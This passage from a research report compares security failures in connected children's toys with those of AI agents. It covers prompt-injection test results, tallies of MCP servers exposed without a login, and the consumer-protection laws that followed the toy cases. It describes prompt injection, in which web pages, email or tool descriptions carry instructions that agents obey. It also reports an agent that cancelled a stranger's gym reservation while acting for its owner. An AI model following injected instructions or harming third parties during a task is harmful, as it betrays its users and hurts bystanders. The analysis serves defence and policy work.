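The browser result is striking because browsers are hard to defend. Anthropic points out that every web page, advertisement and embedded document can carry instructions, and that a browser agent can act on them in many ways, such as filling in forms and downloading files. No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but that result is still compatible with a small real failure rate. If the scenarios were a random sample of what users meet, a defence that failed 2 per cent of the time would still show no failures in about one such test in 14.

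Repeated attempts probably matter most for a consumer. A website can lock out somebody who keeps guessing passwords, but a mailbox keeps accepting messages from anyone, and an attacker who fails with one family can write to the next. The gap between GPT-6 Sol's two scores is just as relevant, because most cases in this section involved text that the assistant fetched for its owner rather than an attacker talking to it directly.

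Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says that the model performed about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test reported. It adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings, so resistance to one kind of misuse does not guarantee resistance to another.

Outside testers report less reassuring results. In November 2026 the security company PromptArmor, which shares its name with the detector above, published *FrontierBreach*. It sets models long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor builds its attacks from ones it has seen in the real world. It sells security services, so its incentives are opposite to the laboratories', but one working attack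 is enough to show that a model is not immune.

### Containing the problem or solving it by design

Many specialists think developers can limit prompt injection but not eliminate it. David C expects there may never be a complete cure and advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it. He says that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. On this view, developers should also keep detailed logs of what the model reads and which tools it calls, because an attacker usually needs several tries and the failed ones leave traces.

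Others are more hopeful. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and was more excited by this result than by any of the model's other scores. Gruss thought the long-term answer was a redesign that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, either inside the models or in the software around them. CaMeL shows that the software can already be redesigned this way for tasks that an agent can plan in advance.

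The two camps disagree more about which products can tolerate the risk than about the facts. David C also recommends fixed safeguards outside the model and cites the CaMeL paper as an early example. The hopeful case is strongest for an agent with a narrow job, such as adding events to a calendar, where the plan is short and the worst outcome is a wrong date. It is much weaker for a general assistant that reads messages from anyone, decides what to do as it goes along and can open a camera, send files or spend money. Falling attack rates help there, but an attacker needs only one success, and the Gemini study showed that an ordinary question can trigger an attack.

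## Which failures recur, and what is new in agents

Prompt injection can succeed even when every login works properly. Most other faults in the agents of 2024 to 2026 were more ordinary and had appeared in connected toys up to a decade earlier.

### Eight failures in ten cases

In the table, "yes" means a public source supports the failure, and "arguable" means the sources conflict or the fault only partly fits the category. An empty cell means no failure of that kind is on record, though one may still have occurred. A Bluetooth connection without a pairing check counts as a service without a login. Data counts as kept too long if the maker had said it would delete the data sooner or not store it.

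| Case | No login on a reachable service | Login without authorisation | Real data in test systems or kept too long | Secrets shipped in the product | Outside words accepted as the owner's | No route for reports | No working updates | Untrue security claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTech | | Yes | Arguable | | | Yes | | Yes |
| My Friend Cayla | Yes | | | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
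| Hello Barbie | | | | Yes | | | | |
| CloudPets | Yes | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bondu | | Yes | | | | Arguable | | |
| Eiliko | Yes | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Rabbit r1 | | | | Arguable | | | | |
| OpenClaw | Arguable | Arguable | | | Arguable | | | |
| Moltbook | Yes | | | | Yes | | | |
| Google Home, Copilot, Gemini and the coding agents | | | | | Yes | | | |

CloudPets and Eiliko have marks in the same six columns, although they are ten years apart and only Eiliko has a language model. Their marks differ only for the missing fix, which is arguable for Eiliko because its flaw became public in October 2026 and Energize Lab may still repair it.

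The other arguable cells concern VTech and Bondu. VTech's test environment held working passwords for its live systems, a different mistake from leaving families' records there. The messages stolen from VTech were up to a year old, but its 30-day rule may not have covered all of them. Bondu had no published contact for security reports, yet the researchers reached its chief executive within two hours. Bondu also kept nearly every transcript, and that cell is empty only because the company is not known to have promised otherwise.

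Rabbit wrote service keys into its code. Outsiders found them after the code leaked, and nobody has shown that the keys were on the device itself. All of OpenClaw's marks are arguable because its owners run the software themselves. Many early control panels were open, but researchers disagreed about whether the project or its users had opened them. OpenClaw gives full control to anyone with the shared token, but this is a documented choice. A few skills contained instructions meant to redirect the agent, but owners had to install those skills first.

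Seven of the ten cases in the table had a missing login or missing authorisation, and six treated outside words as the owner's. The two failures overlap because weak access control let the outside words in at Cayla, CloudPets, Eiliko and Moltbook.

The last three columns, on how a company behaves after a mistake, have no marks for agents. One reason is probably that software is easier to repair than hardware. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports on a new public database in which 49.8 per cent of robot flaws had a confirmed fix, compared with 90 per cent of AI software flaws. Another reason is that regulators investigated VTech's security claims in detail, and no regulator is known to have done the same for these agents.

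### How common the faults are in toys

Tests of several toys at once are a better guide to how common a fault is than famous failures are. In December 2017, Sarah Jamie Lewis tested six toys for the VPN-review site Top10VPN and found all six vulnerable, five of them critically (*Assessment of the Privacy and Security of Smart Toys Marketed to Children*). A 2018 study of three toys, *Security and Privacy Analyses of Internet of Things Children's Toys*, found secret keys in source code and users' personal information in crash reports, and concluded that the toys broke their makers' own privacy policies.

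NCC Group's Lewis found 20 issues in seven toys in 2019, of which two were high-risk, three medium and the rest low. One pair of walkie-talkies did not check which device they were connecting to, so a stranger with the same model could, under certain conditions, hold a conversation with a child up to 150 metres away. Which? had commissioned the work and had run its first tests two years earlier. It told DIGIT that it was "extremely worrying" to be reporting similar issues again.

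The University of Basel's study of twelve toys is one of the broadest. *How smart toys spy on kids* (Jacobs, 2024) reports that neither the Toniebox, a popular audio player, nor the Tiptoi pen's charging station encrypted its traffic securely. The Toniebox recorded which figurine a child placed on it, when playback stopped and where the child rewound, and sent this data to its maker. The Tiptoi pen did not record how a child used it. Some of the toys' apps asked for access to a phone's location or microphone without needing it.

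The researchers' summary, the University of Basel's *How smart toys spy on kids*, adds that most companies did not answer requests for the data they held, and that none of the toys was as bad as the "Hello Barbie" scandal. This is mildly encouraging, though Hello Barbie's record was never as bad as its reputation. A later Basel study looked at Grok, an AI toy from Curio. According to the University of Basel's *Featured on SRF News*, the toy sent data to its servers continuously whenever it was switched on. The researchers inferred that it could be used to listen to a room, but had not shown that anyone did so.

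Mozilla's 2025 audit covered ten toys chosen for their popularity, including an Amazon tablet and a Huawei watch. Six of the ten had weaknesses in their servers or authentication, according to the *Smart Toy Security Report* by Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy services.

Missing or weak authentication still turned up in tests in 2018, 2019 and 2025, after the publicity over Cayla and CloudPets. The tests do not show a trend, because each team chose different toys and looked for different problems.

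### The Bluetooth fault in 2021 and 2026

Fisher-Price, a Mattel brand, had sold the Chatter telephone for about 60 years as a toy without electronics. In 2021 it released a $60 version that works as a Bluetooth headset for a real phone. Munro, who had made the Cayla doll swear in 2015, tested it with the news site TechCrunch. Munro (2021) explains in *Audio bugging with the Fisher Price Chatter Bluetooth Telephone* that it connected to any phone in range that tried to connect, without a code or a button press.

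The Chatter telephone's microphone and loudspeaker worked only when someone had lifted the handset or pressed the speakerphone button, a safeguard that Cayla lacked. Hello Barbie's belt button was similar, but it stopped the recording as soon as the child let go, while a child can easily leave a handset lying on the floor. Munro found that the phone answered incoming calls by itself when the handset was left off. A stranger could also make the phone ring, and a child would probably pick it up.

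Mattel told Munro that the phone was a toy for adults, not children. TechRadar's *The revamp of this classic Christmas toy* quotes another defence, that the phone could be discovered only "within a narrow window of time", but TechCrunch found that it was still open to connections after an hour. In Which?'s *Kids' karaoke machines and smart toys from Mattel and VTech*, Singing Machine similarly said that owners had to put its karaoke machine into pairing mode by hand, but Which?'s test contradicted this.

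On 27 August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two separate ways to take over Unitree's G1 EDU, a humanoid robot. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), one began over Bluetooth, where the robot accepted the first setup messages without pairing. Unlike Cayla, the robot protected the important steps with a key, but Unitree's cloud service would give that key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot. Combined with a further bug, this let an attacker control the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers.

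The G1 therefore combined Cayla's fault with Bondu's, and neither alone would have been enough for the attack. Unitree responded much better than Mattel had. It added the ownership check in July, before Laflamme published, and paid $6,700 in bounties. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., a firmware update on 1 September blocks the whole attack, though Laflamme has not checked it.

Other household robots have had similar problems. Every Shark robot vacuum carried a digital certificate that identified it to the company's cloud service, and an attacker could use a certificate taken from one vacuum to command others. SharkNinja, the maker, corrected the permissions on its servers in July 2026, so owners had nothing to install. Of the 255 robot flaws in the new database, attackers could exploit 167 over a network with no login and no action by the user.

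### Tool servers without a login

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server lists a service's tools and carries out agents' requests. Some of these servers run on the owner's computer, where strangers cannot reach them. Others are on the internet and, like CloudPets' database, need a login to keep strangers out.

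Several security companies have counted exposed MCP servers. Oliveira and Fiser scanned twice for Trend Micro (*Update on Exposed MCP Servers*), Goldberg scanned for Knostic (*Exposing the Unseen*), and Cruz published Bitsight's count (*Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?*). Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* has the largest total. These companies sell protection against what they found, but academic and independent researchers also found many open servers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*) and Padilla (2026, *Exposed by Design*) contacted live servers, while Kraishan (2026, *Same Name, Different Server*) searched servers' source code.

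| Date | Source | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Oliveira and Fiser | Exposed servers with no client authentication or encryption | 492 |
| 2025 | Goldberg | Exposed servers | 1,862; all 119 checked by hand listed their tools without a login |
| December 2025 | Cruz | Exposed servers with no authorisation | About 1,000 |
| 2026 | Oliveira and Fiser | Exposed servers, second scan | 1,467 |
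| April 2026 | Censys | Reachable services, with or without a login | 12,520 |
| May 2026 | Zhou and colleagues | Live servers with no authentication | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.55%) |
| July 2026 | Padilla | Live servers without OAuth | 91.8% of 414 |
| September 2026 | Kraishan | Servers whose code suggests unauthenticated access | 9.57% of 14,353 |

Zhou and colleagues' figure of 40.55 per cent is probably the best estimate of the share of internet-facing servers that have no login. They sent each candidate server an opening message and kept only those that answered correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one false positive.

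Padilla's much higher figure counts servers that lack OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant a program access without giving it a password, and so includes servers that rely on a fixed key instead. By the same measure, about 70 per cent of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found lacked OAuth. Kraishan's lower figure includes servers that run only on their owners' computers, and is somewhat too high. A manual check confirmed 30 of the 42 findings checked, which would lower the rate to about 7 per cent.

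Most of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them, and Cruz found some that gave access only to public documentation. But one server, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone read more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home addresses.

Requiring a login did not guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues closely examined 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all.

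Older mistakes recur in this software too. Oliveira and Fiser found that 48 per cent of more than 19,000 MCP servers advised users to keep passwords and keys in unprotected files. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimates that between 600 and 1,650 of about 19,000 code repositories contain flaws an attacker could exploit. SQL injection, which the intruder used to break into VTech, is among the most common of these flaws.

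The MCP specification is partly responsible for this, much as the Bluetooth standard was for Cayla. Its first version did not require authentication for remote servers. A revision in March 2025 adopted OAuth, but authorisation remained optional, as Cruz points out. The Bluetooth standard likewise allows "Just Works" pairing. In both cases a developer could follow the standard and build a working product without noticing that anything was missing.

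### What agents add

Faulty toys exposed what families had said to them or let strangers speak through them, and a faulty agent can also expose whatever its owner has connected to it. Kraishan notes that an MCP server runs with the user's credentials, files and position on the network. Censys counted 687 reachable services that offered control of a computer, about 90 of which had tools named for running commands. One seemed to belong to a personal laptop and offered access to its clipboard. Censys did not try any of these tools and suspects that some exposed servers are decoys or templates, but an attacker who finds a real one can do serious harm without exploiting another flaw.

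An agent can also do harm when nobody has attacked it. The OpenClaw agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation was acting for its rightful owner on a genuine request, with no malicious text in its input. The table has no row for this case because the eight failures it lists are all weaknesses that let outsiders in, and the only such weakness here was on the gym's website. Cayla could give a wrong answer, and the AI toys that PIRG tested gave some alarming ones, but a person still had to act on them. Better checks on who is connecting, the usual fix for a toy's faults, do not stop an agent from misjudging what its owner would accept.

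Steering a device through content is only partly new. Cayla repeated words from strangers, and the Whopper advertisement gave orders to speakers in people's homes. With agents, the words can now arrive by a route the owner wants to keep open, such as email, and can set off actions. Even a tool's description can contain instructions. Padilla points out that an agent reads these descriptions as trusted text before deciding what to do, so the writer of a malicious tool can address the agent directly.

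The tool may also change after the owner has approved it. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 MCP servers and found that 40.6 per cent had changed their public description or destination without changing their identifiers. Most of these changes are probably harmless, since even a rewritten description counts. But 370 servers had moved to a different host while keeping the same name, and the protocol does not notify people who have already installed them. The official registry keeps no record of the tool definitions. CloudPets' app had a similar weakness because it linked to an abandoned web address.

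### Whether haste was the cause

A common explanation for these failures is that makers were in a hurry. NCC Group's Lewis thought that production cost and time to market probably accounted for the low level of security in connected toys. Lewis was drawing on the firm's experience, not on data, but the toy calendar makes the idea plausible. Hello Barbie reached shops in November 2015, before its security audit was finished. The National (2025) reports a similar worry that makers are rushing AI into toys, often without proper safeguards.

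The evidence of haste is stronger for agents than for toys. Moltbook's founder launched a site without writing its code, and OpenClaw's visible installations multiplied about twentyfold in under a week. Cruz blames the rush to get MCP servers working. Briefly's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* says that developers often set up Clawdbot, as OpenClaw was first called, quickly on rented servers without applying the right security settings. Padilla found that 41.6 per cent of the servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later, and compares the pace to that of a weekend project. That figure is limited evidence of haste, because people may also switch off a carefully made demonstration after a few days.

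Haste is a poor explanation for the failures at the larger and older companies. VTech had revenue of almost $2 billion and had been running its online services for years when it was breached. Four years later, Which? found flaws in toys from VTech and other makers. Mattel released the Chatter telephone six years after it sold a doll with a much better control on its microphone. Genesis had almost two years between Munro's demonstration and Christmas 2016 to secure Cayla's pairing, and in that time it released a new doll with the same fault. A deadline can explain why a company releases a product with a flaw, but these makers kept selling products with flaws that they or their competitors already knew about.

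Suppliers explain some of these failures, but they can also improve security. Spiral Toys left its servers to another company, and nobody in the supply chain answered the warnings. Mattel relied on ToyTalk, a specialist that began fixing Hello Barbie's flaws on the day it heard of them. A supplier can therefore provide skills that a toy maker lacks, as long as somebody is clearly responsible for security.

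Weak liability probably explains the lasting flaws better than haste does. VTech's American customers failed in court, and the company paid only a small penalty. Spiral Toys collapsed for other reasons. A pairing button adds to the cost of every doll, while the family bears most of the harm from leaving it out, so even a maker with plenty of time has little reason to add one.

Nearly all the cases here became known because something went wrong, and products rushed out without trouble don't make the news. A fair test of whether haste causes these failures would compare hurried and unhurried products, and only Kraishan's census comes close. If haste were the main cause, new projects should be the worst, but in the census older repositories were more likely to have serious findings, as were larger ones. Some of the older ones may date from before the standard included any login, so this does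 not rule haste out. Haste alone also can't explain why nearly three in five of the live servers that Zhou and colleagues reached required credentials, since all of them were built within about 18 months of the standard's release.

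## Laws and standards that followed the toy cases, and whether they reach agents

When the toy cases became public, regulators mostly had to rely on laws written for other purposes, such as COPPA against VTech and a German law on spying devices against Cayla. Legislators have since written security rules specifically for connected products, and the FTC has tightened COPPA. Several of the strictest rules do not fully apply yet.

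| Rule | Applies from | Main requirement | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 327 | 1 January 2020 | "Reasonable" security features in connected devices | State attorney general and local public lawyers |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | June 2020 (the version UK law uses) | A voluntary baseline for consumer devices | Nobody, unless a law adopts it |
| UK product security regime | 29 April 2024 | Password rules, a contact for reports, a stated update period | Office for Product Safety and Standards |
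| Amended COPPA rule | 23 June 2025, with compliance by 22 April 2026 | A written security programme and limits on keeping data | FTC and state attorneys general |
| EU radio equipment rules | 1 August 2025 | Protection of networks, personal data and payments | National authorities |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for the rest | Security throughout a product's life | National authorities |
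| California's SB 867 | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 | No sale of toys with companion chatbots | Civil lawsuits |
| EU Toy Safety Regulation | 1 August 2030 | A safety assessment that can include mental health | National authorities |

### The doll at the hearing

California's SB 327 has the best-documented link to a toy. State senator Hannah-Beth Jackson introduced it on 13 February 2017 as the "Teddy Bear and Toaster Act", according to Marshall and Millar's *California Considers Connected Product Security and Data Collection Notice Requirements*. Consumer groups had complained to the FTC about Cayla and the i-Que robot two months earlier, and BuzzFeed's *Toys That Spy On Children Could Be Banned In California* presented the bill as a response. GovTech's *Tech Industry, Lawmakers at Odds Over Rules for Internet-Connected Devices* reports that Jackson held up a Cayla doll at a committee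 hearing that May.

Pen Test Partners, whose founder Munro had made the Cayla doll swear, says the doll's flaws helped prompt the bill. The firm has an interest in saying so, but the hearing supports it. Common Sense Media's *No excuses* (April 2017), a campaign piece for the bill, also cited VTech and CloudPets. The CloudPets leak could have helped the campaign but could not have prompted the bill, because it became public two weeks after Jackson introduced the bill.

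Business groups thought the bill unnecessary. Margaret Gladstein, representing the California Chamber of Commerce and the California Retailers Association, told the committee that existing laws already covered these devices. Her argument was reasonable for VTech, which the FTC penalised under existing law the following January, but weaker for Cayla, because a stranger could listen through the doll without any data passing through its maker's servers. Critics also objected that the bill did not define "reasonable" security. Senator Bob Hertzberg said, "I see a hundred holes in this deal," but eventually voted for it.

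The early version of Senate Bill 327 required a device to give a visible or audible signal whenever it collected data. Common Sense Media pointed out that the Amazon Echo and a toy dinosaur from CogniToys already had lights that did this. The final law, reproduced in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018), omits this requirement, which was the part of the bill that most directly addressed a doll with a hidden microphone.

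The final law requires manufacturers to equip each connected device with security features that suit its function and the information it handles. These must be designed to protect the device and its information from unauthorised access. Devices that connect to the internet only indirectly also count if they have a Bluetooth address, so the law would cover a doll like Cayla. If people can log in to a device from outside the home network, the maker can normally comply by giving each device a unique password or making the user set up a new login before first use.

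The vague word "reasonable" is useful because a government lawyer could argue that a doll that accepts any phone in range has no reasonable security. The law is less clear about servers, because it protects information "contained" in the device, and the CloudPets database was on a rented computer.

Families cannot sue under SB 327. Tripwire's *California IoT Security Law* adds that the law sets no penalties and does not make importers or resellers responsible, so a foreign maker may be out of reach. Genesis and Spiral Toys were Californian companies, but Energize Lab is in Shenzhen.

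### The UK's three duties, tested on three toys

The European standards body ETSI publishes EN 303 645, a voluntary security baseline for consumer devices. The UK made a small part of it compulsory. According to *Regulations*, the government's guidance for manufacturers, the UK's three duties come from the first three principles of an earlier code of practice and align with key parts of the ETSI standard.

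The details are in *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), a set of regulations that took effect in April 2024:

1. Passwords must be unique to each product or chosen by the user. A unique password must not be easy to guess.
2. The maker must publish a contact for reporting security problems, and say when the person reporting will receive an acknowledgement and progress updates.
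3. The maker must publish the minimum period for which it will provide security updates, with an end date, and may not shorten it later.

A maker counts as complying if it follows the matching ETSI provisions or if its product holds a current security label from certain Japanese or Singaporean schemes. Tablets without a mobile connection are generally exempt unless the maker designed them exclusively for children under 14, so a tablet like VTech's could be covered.

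Suppose that Cayla, CloudPets and Eiliko all went on sale in Britain today. The duties would catch surprisingly few of their faults:

| | Cayla | CloudPets | Eiliko |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passwords** | Misses the open Bluetooth connection | Misses the open database and Bluetooth connection, and permits one-letter passwords | Misses the open servers |
| **Reporting contact** | Little help, since the maker knew of the flaw | Catches the lack of a working contact | Catches the lack of a working contact, if the maker published none |
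| **Update period** | Buyers would see an end date | Buyers would see an end date | Buyers would see an end date |

The password duty applies to the passwords a product has but does not require it to have one. Cayla let any phone connect without a password, so the duty would not have applied. Genesis could have given every doll the same pairing PIN without breaking the rule, because the regulations exclude PINs for pairing over connections, such as Bluetooth, that do not use internet protocols. They also exclude cryptographic keys, such as the one Genesis shipped in every copy of Cayla's app.

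The password duty covers only the device, the software already on it and software that the user must install on it. It therefore doesn't cover the CloudPets database or Eiliko's servers, which also had no login. Parents' CloudPets accounts did have passwords, but the duty probably doesn't cover them either, because they were not on the toy. Even if it did, it bans guessable passwords only when the maker sets them, so a parent could still choose a single letter.

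The reporting duty goes further and covers software used "in connection with" any of the product's intended purposes, which plausibly includes the phone app and the servers. The duty would have given Gevers and Stone somewhere to write about CloudPets, and Azdoufal a proper contact at Energize Lab. The maker must publish when it will reply, but the regulations do not separately require it to read the report or repair the flaw. Spiral Toys did send Gevers an automatic acknowledgement.

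The third duty would have required the maker to tell parents how long to expect updates, but it sets no minimum length and does not require a maker to fix any particular flaw. It would also have been of little use once Spiral Toys had collapsed. The UK regime places duties on retailers too. A British shop that knew a toy had no reporting contact would have to act, whereas American retailers dropped CloudPets voluntarily after campaigners approached them.

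The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the regime. According to its *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024), it can order a company to comply, stop sales or recall products. It can also impose a penalty of up to £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 a day if the company keeps breaking the rules after the payment deadline.

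OPSS does not seem to have used these powers publicly. Its published actions from April 2025 to March 2026 include notices about four toys with magnets, accessible batteries or small parts, but none under the connected-product rules. The list for the previous six months has no heading for product security. OPSS may have settled some cases with advice, which would not appear in these lists. Before the regime began, Pen Test Partners complained that governments had weakened the rules for connected devices and did not enforce those they had.

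### EU rules that extend to the servers

The EU's radio equipment rules protect personal data on toys that contain a radio, even if the toy doesn't connect to the internet itself, so they would cover Cayla's Bluetooth connection. Makers can use the EN 18031 family of standards to show that they comply. Eurofins' *THL Monthly Bulletin April 2025* (2025) lists one of these, on equipment that handles virtual money, under Commission Decision (EU) 2025/138. The decision also partly addresses the gap left by the UK's password duty, because following the standards is not enough to show compliance if users can choose to have no password.

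The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), goes much further. It places connected toys among products that need a stricter assessment before sale. It covers a product and any remote data processing the product needs to work, as long as the maker or somebody working for it developed the processing software. One example it gives is a database that a mobile app depends on.

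This closely describes CloudPets, whose app could not deliver messages without the server. Spiral Toys would have been responsible for the database although it left the servers to another company. The Act would also cover the servers that stored Eiliko's memories. It is less certain whether the Act would cover Bondu's staff portal. The toy could talk to a child without the portal, but the portal gave access to profiles that the toy needed.

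From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to protect products against unauthorised access and handle reported vulnerabilities properly. Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that national authorities will enforce the Act. The duty to report vulnerabilities and incidents to the authorities started on 11 September 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. It applies to severe incidents and to vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. The Verge published the Eiliko flaw about five weeks later, but nobody has shown that criminals used it, so Energize Lab might have had nothing to report even if it sold the robot in the EU. If the duty had applied when criminals deleted Spiral Toys' databases, the company would have found it harder to stay silent.

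The new Toy Safety Regulation replaces the 2009 directive, which the Norwegian Consumer Council had criticised for ignoring digital security. Unlike the directive, it applies directly in every member state (Taylor Wessing, 2026). According to the European Parliament's *Toy safety*, makers should ensure, where appropriate, that digital toys do not endanger children's mental health. This is more relevant to an AI toy's unsuitable answers than to an open server. Connected toys must also meet the cybersecurity standards in related EU laws, according to Eurofins' *EU Adopts New Regulation to Strengthen Toy Safety Across Europe*.

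The EU's new toy safety regulation will take a long time to have its full effect. Bureau Veritas' *EU Toy Safety Regulation 2025/2509 Published* notes that toys that meet the old rules and reach the market before August 2030 can stay on sale indefinitely. Member states have until August 2028 to set their penalties, according to Nemko's *EU Toy Safety Regulation*.

### Limits on keeping children's data

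Whether COPPA applies depends on whose data a service collects, so it can cover a company's servers whether or not the child uses a toy. The amended rule resembles the FTC's order against VTech but covers every operator subject to COPPA. According to Venable's *FTC Finalizes COPPA Rule Changes* (2025), an operator must have a written security programme, put at least one employee in charge of it and assess its risks every year. The rule's text, reproduced in EdLaw's *Security, retention and deletion*, also requires safeguards that suit the sensitivity of the information.

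The change that matters most for AI toys is the limit on keeping data, which the FTC's complaint against VTech did not address. Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) notes that operators may no longer keep a child's data indefinitely, and that the FTC's commentary requires parental consent for using it to train AI. McDermott's *FTC Finalizes Amendments to the COPPA Rule* explains that operators must publish why they collect the data, why they need to keep it and when they will delete it. Researchers reported Bondu's store of transcripts three months before the compliance deadline, so these requirements did not yet apply to the company.

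In *Updated COPPA Rule (Finally) Finalized Today* (2025), the privacy group EPIC welcomed the amendments. Venable reports that Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, supported naming the companies that receive children's data but worried that operators might need new parental consent for every new supplier. That could burden a toy maker that often switches language models, though parents might want to know when a different company starts receiving their child's words.

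The FTC is the main enforcer, and the Federal Register (1999) notes that state attorneys general can also bring cases.

### California's four-year pause

On 10 September 2026, California enacted SB 867, which bans the sale of chatbot toys instead of setting security requirements for them. The law prohibits anyone from making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot, or possessing one with intent to sell it (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026), so families can keep the toys they already own.

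The text of SB 867 gives an end date of 1 January 2031 but no start date. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 867* (2026) records that the bill is not an urgency measure, so it takes effect on the 1 January after enactment. ToyNews' *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026) reports the same date. The committee expected civil suits for court orders, damages and lawyers' fees, which makes this law easier for families to use than SB 327.

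A toy counts if its maker designed, marketed or manufactured it for play by children under 16. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

Bondu's toys seem to fit this definition. Eiliko's status is less certain, because adults use it too and Energize Lab could argue that it is not a toy. CloudPets only passed on recorded messages, so the pause would not apply to it. Because the law bans toys for having a chatbot, regardless of their security, it does not ban a toy that has an open database but no chatbot.

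Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, has emphasised what the toys say to children. His office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* cites toys that discuss sexually explicit topics. Children Now's *SB 867 Moratorium AI Powered Toys Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that existing safety rules are outdated and that legislators need the four-year moratorium to modernise them. The Senate approved the final version 39 to 0.

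Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objected that the bill was too broad and would deny children potentially beneficial technology. The California Legislature's analysis lists the Civil Justice Association of California and the California Retailers Association as opponents. The retailers' association had also opposed SB 327 nine years earlier. The objection about breadth has some force, because a maker cannot escape the ban by proving its toy is safe. The temporary ban will be easier to justify if legislators use the time to decide what would count as proof of safety.

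### A software agent with no device

Device laws mostly don't cover an agent that someone installs on a computer. SB 327 covers only a "device, or other physical object". It also exempts device makers from responsibility for unaffiliated software that users add, and it exempts software marketplaces from checking compliance. Both exemptions seem to apply to an OpenClaw skill written by a stranger and downloaded from ClawHub.

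The UK's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* covers products that can connect to the internet or a network. Its regulations exempt ordinary desktop and laptop computers, and their duties concern a product's hardware and accompanying software. The Rabbit r1 is a device, so the rules could cover it if it were sold in the UK, but the password duty excludes service keys such as those Rabbit wrote into its code.

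The Cyber Resilience Act is different because it covers software sold without a device. Better Regulation's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) gives the wording, "a software or hardware product and its remote data processing solutions". According to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, the European Commission published guidance on the Act's scope on 27 July 2026. Three limits in the Act matter for agents:

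- **Free software.** Open-source software that its maker does not monetise is generally outside the Act, even if companies help fund it. The Act's full duties may therefore not apply to OpenClaw. Its foundation might qualify as an "open-source software steward", which has lighter duties, if it supports software intended for commercial use.
- **Hosted services.** Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the guidance separates software products from services that companies merely provide remotely. An assistant that people use only through a website may therefore fall outside the Act, while the same assistant sold as an app could bring its servers within it. Moltbook, which was a website, would probably be outside. A separate EU directive applies to medium-sized and larger cloud providers.
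- **Outside suppliers.** The Act excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. A toy maker would have to secure its own servers, but it would not be responsible in the same way for a language model that it rents from OpenAI or Google.

The Act will be difficult to apply to prompt injection, even for agents it covers. It requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. That test is clear for an open database but less clear for prompt injection, which David C and others expect may never be completely cured. If authorities counted prompt injection itself as a vulnerability, a maker might be unable to sell any general-purpose agent that reads email. If they counted only specific working attacks, such as EchoLeak, the requirement would be manageable, but new attacks would keep appearing. The second reading seems more likely because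 the first would come close to banning these products.

Voluntary standards fit agents better. In 2025 ETSI published a security baseline for AI models and systems that applies even without a physical device. The UK's regulations refer only to the older standard for devices, so they don't require makers to follow the AI baseline.

The US standards agency NIST asked for public comments on agent security in early 2026, and CAISI, which is part of NIST, launched an initiative on agent standards that February. NIST's standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them, as UK law did with parts of ETSI's device standard. For now, an American whose agent leaks data has to rely mainly on general consumer protection, privacy and breach-notification laws.

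These product rules mainly protect products from misuse by outsiders, so they offer little help when an agent harms someone else while working for its owner. The OpenClaw agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation had not been hacked. The security fault was on the gym's website, and even in Europe the Cyber Resilience Act would probably not have covered it, because the act does not apply to websites unconnected to a product's functions.

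## Which protective measures carried over to agents

Laws on connected devices don't cover most software agents, so users depend largely on what developers do voluntarily. AI companies have adopted some of the practices that the toy cases showed were needed, especially quick updates and ways to report flaws. They have been slower to require logins and limit permissions, and have done little to reduce the data they keep.

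### Login by default

Strangers could access Cayla and CloudPets because nothing checked who was connecting. For agents, the same check matters most on MCP servers, which many agents use to reach outside tools.

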